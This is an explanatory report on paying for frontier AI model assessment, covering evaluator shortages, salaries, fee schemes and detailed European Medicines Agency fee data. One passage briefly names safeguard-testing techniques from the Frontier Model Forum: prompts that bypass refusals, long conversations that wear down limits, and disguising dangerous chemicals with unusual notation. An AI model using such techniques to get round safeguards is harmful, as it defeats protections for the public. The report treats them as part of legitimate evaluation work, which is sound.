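# Paying for frontier AI model assessment through shared expert pools and rapporteur fees

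## Frontier model assessment and the ways of paying for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Assessing one means examining its capabilities, risks and safeguards to inform a decision, such as whether to release it or whether the precautions around it are adequate. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, do much of this work with their own staff. Outside evaluators (organisations that developers do not own) and government institutes also do some of it.

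Few people can assess frontier AI models well, and demand for them is growing. One proposal is to create a pool of experts that several authorities can call on, and to pay for their work by the assessment. The European Union already pays national agencies this way to assess new medicines. Whether the same arrangement would increase oversight of AI depends largely on whether the shortage is of money or of people.

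### What an assessment consists of

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests the capabilities of frontier models on a large suite of tasks. It scores each task's difficulty by how long human testers took to do it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that frontier models could complete on the original suite doubled every four months. METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. In their report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

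Each such test is an evaluation, and an assessment can include many. It can also include verification, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. The paper uses "audit" only for a systematic assessment based on deep access to non-public information.

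People who test safeguards try to make the model do what its developer has tried to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes techniques such as prompts that bypass a model's refusals, long conversations that gradually wear down its limits, and requests that disguise a dangerous chemical with unusual notation. Such tests have often shown that safety training changes a model only shallowly and leaves the harmful capability accessible.

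The rest of the work is mostly reading and argument. Reviewers ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only general microbiology, and whether the developer has treated a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence that the risk is absent. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Skill at running tests is not enough to reach a view like that, because the reviewer has to weigh the developer's whole case.

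### Access, computing power and skill

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise, independence and access as requirements for an evaluator. The company has begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, but there are limits on what METR can publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

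Most evaluators work with far less. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research finding that black-box access, which only lets a tester send prompts and read replies, is insufficient for many rigorous audits. More money would not fix this, since the developer decides who gets access.

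Larger tests cost more because they use more computing power, and some need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

The Frontier Model Forum says the field particularly needs people who combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a subject such as biosecurity, and that this combination is rare. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that anyone who writes the hardest test questions must also be familiar with the ways AI systems fail and skilled in designing tests. It argues that ten thousand lesser experts cannot replace a hundred excellent ones, because the lesser experts' questions cluster in the easy and middle range, where frontier models no longer differ. This claim is theoretical and concerns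 writing questions. A less exceptional person might still be able to re-run a developer's tests well from good documentation.

AI has not yet made up for the shortage of top evaluation experts. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

### How scarce assessors are

Brundage and colleagues estimate that in January 2026 the specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They estimate that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The count excludes the developers' own teams and academics who could do the work, so the potential workforce is larger.

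METR's hiring gives some idea of how the market has moved. A late 2024 recruitment notice, *Head of People*, put the team at about 20. By August 2026 it was 35. In 2024 METR advertised research posts at $158,000 to $365,000 a year. A 2026 advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates. The posts may not be identical, but the bottom of the range rose by more than half.

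High pay has not ended the shortage of AI safety staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation could raise the money it needed but was held back by the supply of people. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, summarises the interview and gives METR's top advertised salary as $503,000. Barnes has an interest in drawing recruits to the field, but METR is a charity that depends on donations, so she has little reason to say that money is not the problem, which makes her statement more credible.

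The shortage exists partly because assessors and model builders are largely the same people. METR said in an earlier hiring post that its main bottleneck was researchers and engineers with substantial machine-learning research experience, whom every developer also wants. Liao (2025), in *Why eval startups fail*, observes that people who can design and run good evaluations earn more and have more influence elsewhere in model development. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, but it has no shares to offer. Anthropic and others hold that an evaluator should own no equity in a company it assesses, so an evaluator could not close that gap with shares in the developers either.

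Proposed legislation would increase demand for assessment. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Six METR staff, about a sixth of its August workforce, are taking up the new access at Anthropic alone.

### Who pays, who picks the assessor, and what the payment depends on

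Funding for assessments can come from several sources, and a scheme's name often doesn't make clear how it works. Three questions help distinguish the schemes.

Ways of paying for frontier model assessment differ in who pays, who picks the assessor, and what the payment depends on. Who pays affects how much work gets done and whose interests the assessor has in mind. A developer that picks its own assessor can decline to rehire one who brings bad news. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may drift into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. An assessor who earns a set sum per report has a reason to write more reports, and perhaps quicker ones. A fixed annual grant removes that pressure, but also removes any reward for taking on an extra case.

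| Way of paying | Who pays | Who picks the assessor | What the payment depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own budget | The developer | The developer, as employer | Continued employment |
| Contract with an outside evaluator | The developer | The developer | Terms the two sides negotiate, and the prospect of renewal |
| Regulator's fee-for-service | The developer, at a set rate | The regulator | Each assessment performed |
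| Industry levy | Every developer the rules cover | Whoever runs the fund | The fund's rules; the charge is due with or without an assessment |
| Taxes | The public | The government | The public budget |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator chooses its projects, if a developer grants access | Donors' continued support |

Brundage and colleagues report that assessment organisations now rely on both philanthropy and payments from developers. They list levies, funding pools run by regulators and payment by insurers as alternatives, and think that even a small levy could in some cases support a substantial expansion of assessment. They recommend none of the alternatives, because evidence on how well they work is limited.

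Some support for evaluators comes in kind. METR runs on donations, but developers have given it model access and free usage. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models with systemic risk need to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). Free access lowers an evaluator's costs but does not cover salaries.

Writing a test can also be funded differently from running it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sets out four ways to organise the writing: a government does it, a government works with contractors, outside bodies do it on grants, or AI developers do it themselves. A regulator could therefore pay a fee for each assessment and still use tests that a foundation paid for years earlier.

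The rapporteur idea combines a regulator's fee with an appointed expert, the rapporteur, who leads the assessment and writes the report on which a committee bases its decision. At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the assessment of medicines for EU-wide authorisation, a co-rapporteur normally leads a second, separate team from another country. The company seeking authorisation pays the EMA, which passes part of the fee to the national agencies that did the work. For AI, the developer would pay a set fee to an authority instead of choosing its own assessor. The authority would appoint a rapporteur from the shared pool and pay them from that fee.

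### Adding expertise and moving it

A fee of this kind can have two different effects. Suppose 100 people in the world can lead a frontier assessment, and each costs an employer $400,000 a year and completes four assessments a year. Employers then spend $40 million a year and get 400 assessments. A regulator now introduces fees that bring in another $10 million a year.

If new assessors are easy to train, the extra money pays for 25 of them at the going rate. The total rises to 500 assessments, and each still costs $100,000.

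Now suppose that nobody new can qualify for several years, and that the other employers keep spending $40 million. There is $50 million for the same 100 people, so their pay rises to $500,000 each. The regulator gains 20 assessors and 80 assessments, and the other employers lose the same numbers. The total is still 400 assessments, now at $125,000 each, although the scheme looks like a success because the regulator has a staff and finished reports.

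Between these extremes, the result depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of assessors grows when pay rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is constant at ε, the number of assessors in this example grows by a factor of 1.25 raised to the power ε/(1+ε). With ε equal to 1, the $10 million raises the number of assessors to about 112, each paid roughly $447,000. This increase is slightly under half of the 25 extra people the money could have supported, and the rest of the money goes to higher pay for everyone.

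The assumption that other employers keep their budgets fixed favors the regulator. Developers have far more money than any evaluator, and if they raise salaries to keep their staff, the regulator ends up with fewer than 20 people.

Moving experts is sometimes worthwhile, however. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gives as one reason that the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Josh Engels made a similar move from Google into independent work. These moves didn't increase the number of experts, and they somewhat weakened safety work inside the companies, but they gave the public a better chance of learning what the two researchers find. Moving an expert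 from one outside evaluator to another, or from an evaluator to a regulator's list, achieves much less.

Sources disagree about how long the short run will last. Irwin reports that training may take longer than many people realise. METR's president, Chris Painter, is more hopeful. In an interview summarised by 金融界, he said the field could grow very quickly once there was an industry norm or clear regulation, and that more of the developers' employees might then join. An article in Fortune (2026) makes a similar argument for a bill in the US Congress, saying that a legal market for verification would turn it into a profession and attract engineers. Brundage and colleagues point to universities, where many researchers already have much of the technical skill and could use the extra income. METR's own growth is consistent with either view. It grew by three quarters in under two years while its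 pay offers rose, but a single employer can grow that way by hiring from the others.

Rules that protect independence also affect the supply of assessors. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These would guard against assessors who expect to work for the company they are judging. They would also have delayed Benton, who announced the move to METR two weeks after leaving Anthropic. Developers employ many of the people who could do this work immediately.

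## How European medicine fees pay for national assessors

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has about a thousand staff, but it relies on national medicines agencies to assess new medicines. A company pays a fee for an EMA committee's opinion on its medicine, and part of that fee, called the remuneration, goes to the national agencies. EU law sets both amounts.

### The fee for one application

A company that wants to sell a medicine with a new active substance across the EU pays EMA a fee of €865,200. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/568* (2024), EMA passes €272,200 of this to the rapporteur's agency and €237,100 to the co-rapporteur's. Another €25,500 goes to the agency of a third expert, the rapporteur on EMA's drug safety committee. The three payments total €534,800, or 62% of the fee, and EMA keeps the other €330,400.

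Assessing a generic, which is a copy of an existing medicine, takes much less work. The fee is €177,900, and there is no co-rapporteur. EMA passes on €82,200 of the fee, including only €3,900 for the safety committee's rapporteur.

| What the company pays for | Fee | Passed to national agencies | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New active substance | €865,200 | €534,800 | 62% |
| Biosimilar (a near-copy of a biological medicine) | €732,400 | €510,500 | 70% |
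| New medicine with a known active substance | €690,700 | €389,700 | 56% |
| Generic | €177,900 | €82,200 | 46% |
| Reuse of another company's data with its consent | €172,800 | €52,900 | 31% |
| New use for an authorised medicine | €163,200 | €114,600 | 70% |
| Scientific advice during development, top rate | €98,400 | €49,200 | 50% |
| Annual fee for most authorised medicines | €232,400 | €66,700 | 29% |

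The share varies because lawmakers set the fee and the remuneration separately, each from an estimate of the work. For example, a company pays a lower fee for a biosimilar than for a new active substance, but the rapporteur's agency receives more (€296,200).

The EU adopted these amounts in February 2024, and they include inflation of 5.9% for 2023 and 1.2% for 2024. The European Commission has had to monitor inflation since January 2025 and can adjust the amounts from the start of the following year at the earliest. No increase appears to have followed. EMA's *Fees payable to the European Medicines Agency*, a guide for applicants last updated in August 2026, still refers companies to the regulation's annexes for the amounts.

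### Who receives the money

Every national agency receives the same amount for the same role, and the Commission must keep it that way in any revision. An agency in a country with low salaries therefore has more left over after paying its assessors than one in a country with high salaries. The single rate also prevents agencies from undercutting each other and EMA from offering more to an agency with rare expertise.

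The money goes to the agency rather than to the assessor. EMA's *Fee Regulation working arrangements* (2026) allow direct payment to individuals only if EMA and the agency have agreed to it in advance. Assessors are normally salaried staff, so a particular case affects their agency's budget but does not directly affect their income.

EMA pays the agency that holds the formal appointment, even if that agency has arranged for another one to do the work. The two agencies then settle the payment between themselves. Agencies that form a multinational assessment team can instead ask EMA to pay each of them its share directly. They have to specify the shares before EMA validates the application, so the split reflects expected rather than actual work.

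Fee discounts do not normally reduce what EMA pays the national agencies. A non-profit organisation that seeks an EMA opinion on a medicine meant only for countries outside the EU pays half the usual application fee. If the medicine contains a new active substance, EMA collects €432,600 but owes the agencies €534,800, so it must cover the remaining €102,200 from other funds. There are a few exceptions. For example, EMA waives the annual fee for certain pandemic vaccines held in reserve, and the agencies receive no annual payment for them.

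This protection covers a lot of money. EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) puts the year's reductions and waivers at €87.8 million. Companies paid €36.9 million for 51 applications for new active substances under the new tariff, about 16% less than the full price. The national agencies were still due €27.3 million for those applications at the standard rates, which was about 74% of what companies paid, compared with 62% of the full price.

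EMA also pays for assessments that bring in no fee. In 2025 it waived the fees for 857 applications about testing medicines in children, and paid national agencies €4.7 million for paediatric work. A national agency therefore has no financial reason to prefer a large company's product to one from a small company or a charity if both involve the same amount of work.

### Payment before the opinion

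The company owes the fee on the first day of the procedure and has 30 days from the date of EMA's invoice to pay it. EMA's payment to the national agencies is due on day 120, or day 60 if the assessment follows a shorter timetable.

Day 120 comes well before the committee's opinion, which is normally due by day 210. Around day 120, the committee usually sends the company a list of questions and stops the clock while the company prepares its answers. EMA reports that the clock stopped for an average of 159 days in 2025. If the committee took all 210 days and the whole stop came after day 120, the payment would fall due about eight months before the opinion.

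This timing helps keep the assessors independent. The company has normally paid, and the agencies are entitled to their money, before anyone knows whether the committee will recommend the medicine. Neither the company nor EMA can withhold the agencies' money over an unwelcome conclusion, and the agencies earn no bonus for a favourable one.

It also gives an agency little financial reason to do the later work well. After day 120 the assessors still have to judge the company's answers, and their judgement can decide the case. The agency receives the same sum whether they spend a week on this or two months. Its reputation, its hopes of future appointments and the presence of a co-rapporteur may still keep the standard up.

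EMA pays later for some other kinds of work. It pays inspectors' agencies once it has validated the inspection report. Payment for an opinion on compassionate use, which concerns giving unauthorised medicines to patients who have no good alternative, is due when the committee adopts the opinion. Paying later gives EMA some leverage over unfinished work, and it need not favour approval as long as EMA pays the same for negative and positive opinions.

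### Annual fees after approval

An approved medicine brings national agencies further money every year, even if the application payment is the same for approval and refusal. For a medicine with a new active substance, the company pays an annual fee of €232,400. Of this, the rapporteur's agency receives €32,200, the co-rapporteur's €28,400 and the safety committee rapporteur's €6,100. After about eight and a half years, the rapporteur's agency has received more from the annual fee than for the original assessment.

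The annual fee pays for continued supervision of the medicine, including minor changes to its authorisation and the periodic renewal. The European Union based the fee on an estimate of the average cost of this work, so an agency receives the same amount however much supervision a medicine needs. If the company withdraws the medicine or the Commission revokes the authorisation, the payments stop after a final one, prorated for the part of the year that has passed.

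This gives a national agency a financial interest in approving a medicine and keeping it on the market. The interest is probably weak, because the money is meant to cover work the agency does, the individual assessor does not receive it, and a committee that includes experts from other countries issues the opinion. It would matter most for an agency that depended heavily on EMA income and oversaw many medicines that needed little supervision.

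EMA has a larger stake, because it keeps €165,700 a year from each such medicine. According to EMA, annual fees on centrally authorised human medicines brought in €259.4 million in 2025, while the costs it attributes to them came to €178.9 million. New applications for human medicines brought in €63.0 million and cost €78.5 million to assess. The figures are not exactly comparable, because some of the applications assessed were made under the old fee rules. Still, they suggest that fees on medicines already on the market help pay for assessing new ones and for public health work that earns no fee.

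The European system is therefore only partly fee-for-service. Another charge is close to a levy. Companies pay €230 a year towards EMA's safety monitoring for each medicine that a national agency has authorised, counted separately by country and form. This charge and a smaller one for veterinary medicines raised €31.3 million in 2025, all of which EMA keeps.

### From flat rates to estimated costs

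Rules dating from 1995 governed most fees until the end of 2024. Pink Sheet's *EMA Raises Industry Fees* describes a 1.7% inflation increase under those rules that took the charge for submitting a new drug to almost €287,000. The present fee is three times that, but the comparison exaggerates the rise because the new fee covers all strengths and versions of a medicine, while the old charge was higher if an application included several.

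National agencies generally shared half of the old application fee. This was simple to administer, but half the fee could be too much or too little for a given procedure. The Commission evaluated the system in 2019 and later argued for reform because some fees did not reflect the cost of the work, some payments to national agencies did not match what the agencies spent, and the rules were complicated, partly inconsistent and difficult to change.

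The reform replaced the flat share with an estimate for each procedure. A costing presentation among the papers of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, explains how EMA's own costs were worked out:

total cost = cost per hour × total hours

The cost per hour came from EMA's 2020 budget and its forecasts for 2022 to 2026. The hours came from a survey that EMA's Management Board organised between 2015 and 2017. To project costs, the analysts assumed labour costs would grow 5% a year and other costs 2%.

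The data on hours were between seven and ten years old when the new fees took effect in January 2025. Raising the hourly cost accounts for higher salaries but not for longer assessments. The analysts also assumed that, within each group of staff, an hour cost the same whatever the task. That is reasonable for an agency with a stable salary scale, but it would be a poor assumption for frontier AI, where an hour from someone who can judge a biological weapons evaluation may cost far more than an hour from someone who can re-run a coding test.

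### How governments bargained over the amounts

National agencies wanted to be paid more. One set of comments in the papers of the Council of the EU called for a general adjustment of their remuneration, based on costs that a significant number of agencies had reported for 2022. It also took into account that procedures had become more complex since the data gathering in 2016. The agencies had supplied the 2022 figures "in a very short time".

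The comments included a request for €34,000 for the agency leading an inspection of a medicines factory. The final law sets this payment at €10,800 for an inspection inside the EU and €20,900 for one outside. For the agency leading a clinical trial inspection, the request was €32,000, and the law sets the payment at €18,400 inside the EU and €26,300 outside. The gap was smaller for inspections of blood plasma suppliers, where the request was €20,000 and the law sets €17,900. The comments also included a request for a new payment for the safety committee's rapporteur, which the law now provides, although the request had no cost data to support it.

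The agencies knew best what their work cost but stood to gain from high estimates. Companies would pay most of the bill, so governments had less reason to question their own agencies' figures. The final amounts for inspections suggest that someone did question them, but it is unclear whether the agencies had asked for too much or the law underpays them.

Governments also argued about who could change the amounts later. Germany, supported by France, proposed barring the Commission from changing the division of fees to the disadvantage of national agencies, according to comments published by the Council of the EU. The final law has only a softer version in its preamble, which calls for "special consideration" of a fair distribution if EMA's share were to grow.

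Belgium had more success with its comments, which are also among the papers of the Council of the EU. It asked for the first review of costs to be possible one year, rather than three, after the new fees took effect. The law allows the review from January 2026, which is one year after. Belgium also wanted EMA's Management Board to consult the national agencies on the review, but the final article does not require that.

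EU health ministers wanted the board to have more say in future fee changes, which would strengthen the member states, according to Citeline's *EU Ministers Back Greater Role For Member States In Updating EMA Fees*. A European Parliament committee insisted that the agencies be paid properly for their work, but also that the workload estimates behind the fees be evaluated transparently, according to Citeline's *EMA Fees*. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament seal a compromise* reports that the compromise between Parliament and governments adjusted some amounts for inflation. Fees for veterinary medicines rose less because their market is smaller and more fragmented.

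"Cost-based" therefore describes a negotiated estimate, though the law provides ways to correct it. Once a year, national agencies can send EMA evidence that their costs have changed significantly, using a common format and including documents that let EMA check it. EMA's board can recommend new amounts every three years, or sooner if EMA's legal tasks change. That may happen soon, because a major reform of EU pharmaceutical law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026).

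### What changed in 2025

EMA's total revenue in the first year of the new fees was €607.56 million, 21% more than in 2024. EMA paid €234.67 million of this to national agencies, 33% more than the year before, according to its *Administrative aspects*. Payments to agencies rose by roughly €58 million, and their share of EMA's revenue rose from about 35% to 39%. The breakdown by type of work shows that little of this money depends on new medicines.

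| Work by national agencies, 2025 | Remuneration |
|---|---|
| Annual payments for authorised medicines | €84.6 million |
| Applications to authorise human medicines | €44.9 million |
| Scientific advice on human medicines | €31.5 million |
| Major changes to authorised human medicines | €23.9 million |
| Inspections | €15.2 million |
| Periodic safety reports on human medicines | €14.6 million |
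| Everything else | €20.0 million |

New applications for human medicines provided less than a fifth of the total. The annual payments provided more than a third, and they are predictable enough for an agency to hire permanent staff. Income from applications is much harder to predict because it depends on what companies submit and which agencies are appointed. An AI scheme that paid only for each new model would lack this steady annual income, and there are far fewer frontier models in a year than medicines.

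Most of the 2025 increase came from higher prices. EMA attributes its unusual budget growth to the new fee levels, and mainly to the larger share for national agencies. Growth slows sharply in 2026, when EMA expects fee income to be only 2.5% above the 2025 budget (*Budget 2026*, 2025).

Higher payments can help agencies hire or cover costs that national governments used to bear, but the totals don't distinguish between the two. EMA and the agencies apparently still wanted more expertise. In October 2025, after discussions about resources across the network, EMA's board let agencies use external experts for a wider range of work and recruit them from outside Europe. Each agency decides whether to use these experts and what to pay them. Unlike higher payments for the same staff, this could increase the supply of assessors.

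### What an hour of assessment earns

The new law also requires EMA to publish the hours that national agencies spend on the work. The first figures cover only a few procedures. Rapporteurs' teams reported spending an average of 277 hours on each of ten applications to add or change an approved use of a human medicine. The rapporteur's agency receives €57,300 per application, or about €207 an hour.

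| Procedure and role | Payment | Average hours | Applications reported | Implied pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New use of a human medicine, rapporteur | €57,300 | 277 | 10 | €207 |
| New use of a human medicine, co-rapporteur | €57,300 | 135 | 3 | €424 |
| Veterinary safety or efficacy change, rapporteur | €10,400 | 23 | 26 | €452 |
| Veterinary quality change, rapporteur | €3,800 | 34 | 8 | €112 |
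| Test used to select patients for a medicine, rapporteur | €14,800 | 14 | 1 | €1,057 |

EMA warns that the sample is small and "not fully representative" of the time an assessment takes. Companies paid for 99 applications for new uses in 2025, so ten reports are too few for a reliable average. If the true average were 200 hours, the agency would earn €287 an hour, and at 350 hours it would earn €164. The spread in the table could mean that some of the estimates behind the tariff are badly wrong, or only that a few unusual cases skew the data.

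By law, both agencies receive the same payment for assessing a new use of a medicine, but on these reports the co-rapporteur did half as much work as the rapporteur. Three applications are too few to establish that this is typical. If it is, agencies have a reason to prefer being co-rapporteur, unless being rapporteur brings enough prestige to make up for the extra work.

There are no reported working hours for new active substance applications, which bring national agencies the most fee income in total. At €207 an hour, the rapporteur's €272,200 would pay for about 1,300 hours of work, or most of one person's working year.

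The hourly figure is income for the agency, and it has to cover offices, computer systems, managers and training as well as salaries. An assessor who spent 1,600 hours a year on such work would bring in about €331,000, which comfortably covers these costs at a public agency that pays civil-service salaries. METR advertised research posts in 2026 at $250,000 to $450,000. The same rate would cover the lowest of these salaries and leave something for overheads, but it would not cover the highest, even before computing costs.

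## Which national agencies get the work

In 2025, EMA paid €234.7 million to national agencies in 29 countries (the 27 EU members, Iceland and Norway). Germany received the most, €30.9 million, while Bulgaria received €61,000 and Cyprus €3,500. EMA breaks the payments down by country and type of work, so the figures show how concentrated the work is and which countries specialise.

### How concentrated the payments are

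The five countries with the highest payments received 48% of the money. Some of them are small.

| Country | Payment, 2025 | Share of total | Population (rounded) | Payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €30.9 million | 13.1% | 84 million | €0.37 |
| Netherlands | €26.4 million | 11.2% | 18 million | €1.46 |
| Sweden | €22.3 million | 9.5% | 10.6 million | €2.11 |
| France | €18.0 million | 7.7% | 69 million | €0.26 |
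| Denmark | €14.5 million | 6.2% | 6 million | €2.42 |
| Austria | €14.3 million | 6.1% | 9.2 million | €1.56 |
| Ireland | €13.3 million | 5.6% | 5.4 million | €2.44 |
| Italy | €8.5 million | 3.6% | 59 million | €0.14 |
| Poland | €8.5 million | 3.6% | 37 million | €0.23 |
| Iceland | €2.7 million | 1.1% | 0.39 million | €6.84 |
| Romania | €1.0 million | 0.4% | 19 million | €0.05 |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each country's percentage share. The index would be 10,000 if one country received all the money and about 345 if all 29 received the same amount. EMA's payments give an index of about 685. Dividing 10,000 by that gives 14.6, so the work is about as concentrated as if 14 or 15 countries shared it equally and the rest did none.

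The payments are fairly spread out. If EMA had divided the money by population, the index would have been about 990, because Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland have nearly two-thirds of the people. Those five countries received only a third of the payments. A few small, rich northern countries do far more of the work than their size would suggest, while Italy, Romania and Greece do far less.

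The index would be somewhat lower if calculated by agency instead of by country, because some countries have more than one agency. Germany, for example, has one for vaccines and other biological medicines and another for most other human medicines.

### Why the same fee suits some agencies better

EMA pays every agency the same amount for the same role, but agencies' costs differ. What an agency has left from a case is

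surplus = fee − (hours × cost per hour)

In Austria's submission to the Council of the EU's *Written contributions from delegations*, which pools data from several countries, agencies reported spending an average of 347 hours on an application for a new use of a medicine, at €154.75 an hour, or about €53,700 in total. By law, an agency now receives €57,300 for this work, so the average agency would have a surplus of €3,600 at 2022 costs. If its costs then rose by the inflation that lawmakers built into the fee, it would lose about €250.

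The true average may be lower, since the agencies were asking for more money, but the variation around it matters more. Suppose an experienced agency needs 280 hours for such an application and an inexperienced one needs 450, because its assessors are slower and a senior colleague has to check more of their work.

| Agency | Hours | Cost per hour | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, average salaries | 280 | €155 | €43,400 | €13,900 |
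| Inexperienced, average salaries | 450 | €155 | €69,750 | −€12,450 |
| Inexperienced, low salaries | 450 | €100 | €45,000 | €12,300 |

When agencies pay the same salaries, a uniform fee favours experienced agencies over new ones. Low salaries can make up for inexperience. An agency that needs 450 hours breaks even if each hour costs it €127. The fee is therefore hardest on inexperienced agencies that pay high salaries.

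Suppose the inexperienced agency with average salaries becomes 10% faster with each application. It loses money on the first two and makes a small surplus on the third, but it does not recover its early losses until the fifth. The first case is worth taking only if the agency expects several more. With so few frontier models a year, an agency new to AI assessment would wait longer to recover its losses.

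Agencies' real costs vary widely. Thirteen of them supplied data on 48 reviews of safety concerns about medicines already on sale, and the time spent ranged from 86 to 2,127 hours. Much of that spread must come from the cases, since some safety concerns are far harder to investigate than others. An agency that can tell in advance which cases will be easy could choose those and profit from a flat fee.

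Inspections are probably easier to compare. Three countries reported the cost of leading five inspections of medicines factories outside Europe, at about €22,200 to €50,200 each. The payment set by law is €20,900, so they would have lost money on all five. For clinical trial inspections, the payment is €26,300, which would have covered two of the five reported costs, with only €12 to spare on one of them.

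Counting the hours spent on a case also leaves out most of the cost of training. Austria points out in its submission that new assessors bring in little fee income in their first year because they mostly shadow experienced colleagues. An agency with a large, steady caseload can cover this cost more easily than one that gets two appointments a year.

Some agencies also want the work for reasons other than money. In *Centralised authorisation procedure 2025*, the Danish Medicines Agency says it aims to have as much influence as possible on decisions about new medicines, and through them on the European market. In 2024, Denmark won 14 of 235 appointments (6%) as rapporteur or co-rapporteur for human medicines, although it has little more than 1% of the EU's population.

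### Income from past appointments

The annual payments for authorised medicines, 36% of the 2025 total, reflect appointments that agencies won years ago.

Croatia and Denmark each received €2.06 million in 2025 for assessing applications for new human medicines. Denmark also received €6.6 million in annual payments, compared with €0.7 million for Croatia. Denmark can count on most of that €6.6 million next year even if it wins no new appointments, while Croatia has to keep winning them to pay for a team of the same size.

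The same gap exists between older and newer members of the EU. The 13 countries that have joined since 2004 received 26% of the money for new applications for human medicines, but only 11% of the annual payments. If they keep winning new work at this rate, their share of the annual payments should rise as older medicines leave the market.

Past appointments preserve the ranking of countries more than they concentrate the work. The concentration index is about 740 for annual payments, only slightly higher than the 695 for new human applications.

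### Specialists and large generalists

A country can receive a lot of money for one type of work just because it does a lot of work overall. To check whether it specialises, one can divide its share of payments for that type of work by its share of all payments. A ratio well above 1 suggests specialisation, while one near 1 suggests that the payments only reflect how much work the country does overall.

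| Country | Type of work | Share of that work | Share of all payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Scientific advice, human medicines | 5.5% | 1.1% | 4.8 |
| Portugal | Plans for testing medicines in children | 14.8% | 3.1% | 4.8 |
| Slovenia | Inspections | 3.5% | 0.8% | 4.6 |
| Hungary | Inspections | 7.1% | 1.8% | 4.0 |
| Lithuania | Scientific advice, human medicines | 7.5% | 2.2% | 3.4 |
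| Ireland | Veterinary procedures | 17.6% | 5.6% | 3.1 |
| Austria | Scientific advice, human medicines | 11.6% | 6.1% | 1.9 |
| Sweden | New human medicines | 9.9% | 9.5% | 1.0 |
| Netherlands | New human medicines | 10.0% | 11.2% | 0.9 |

The Netherlands received between 9% and 12% of the money for each of five kinds of work: new human medicines, scientific advice, inspections, veterinary procedures and annual supervision. Sweden focuses more on human medicines and received only about 4% of the payments for inspections and for veterinary procedures. Austria earned more from scientific advice than any other country, including Germany, which has more than nine times as many people.

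Some small agencies depend heavily on one type of work. Scientific advice brought in 65% of Iceland's income from EMA and 45% of Lithuania's. Nearly half of Luxembourg's €434,000 total came from paediatric work.

The ratios show what countries do, which is not always what they are best at. Advising on a trial's design is a much smaller job than assessing a complete application, so it may suit an agency with a few good experts but too few staff for a full team. Hungary and Slovenia may carry out many inspections because their salaries are low, or because they have trained good inspectors. The figures also cover only one year, and in a small country one or two cases can change the ratio a lot.

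There is less evidence of specialisation by disease, because EMA sorts the payments by procedure. But it keeps a list of each country's expertise for agencies looking for partners (EMA, *Multinational assessment teams*, 2025).

Fees can help an agency build a specialist team, but the agency could lose that team if the fees are later cut. Austria's submission warned that if payments for scientific advice fell, some agencies might lose senior experts whom they could not use on other assignments. Small agencies would find it hardest to keep providing the service.

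### Sharing one appointment between countries

EMA has had trouble finding enough assessors for some work. In January 2023, 15 of 67 requests for scientific advice still had no agency after the first round of allocation, according to Austria's submission. One response has been to let agencies share an appointment.

In a multinational assessment team, one agency leads and remains responsible for the quality of the whole report, while others assess parts of the application. A group of Nordic and Baltic countries and Poland came up with the idea in 2012. At first only co-rapporteurs could form such teams. EMA opened them to rapporteurs and to scientific advice in 2015, then to some work on authorised medicines in 2017, and extended that work to any authorised medicine in 2023.

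For a new application, the agencies divide the payment however they like. EMA does not suggest a split or settle disputes about one.

For later changes to a medicine the rules are stricter. The lead agency always receives 10%, and the other 90% follows the parts of the file that contain new data. Only one country can be responsible for each part. Suppose three agencies have agreed to weight manufacturing quality, animal studies and clinical trials at 25:25:50, and the company applies for a new use with no new data on quality. Of the €57,300 payment:

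- the lead agency receives €5,730 for leading the team, plus the payment for any part it assesses itself;
- the agency responsible for animal studies receives €17,190;
- the agency responsible for clinical trials receives €34,380;
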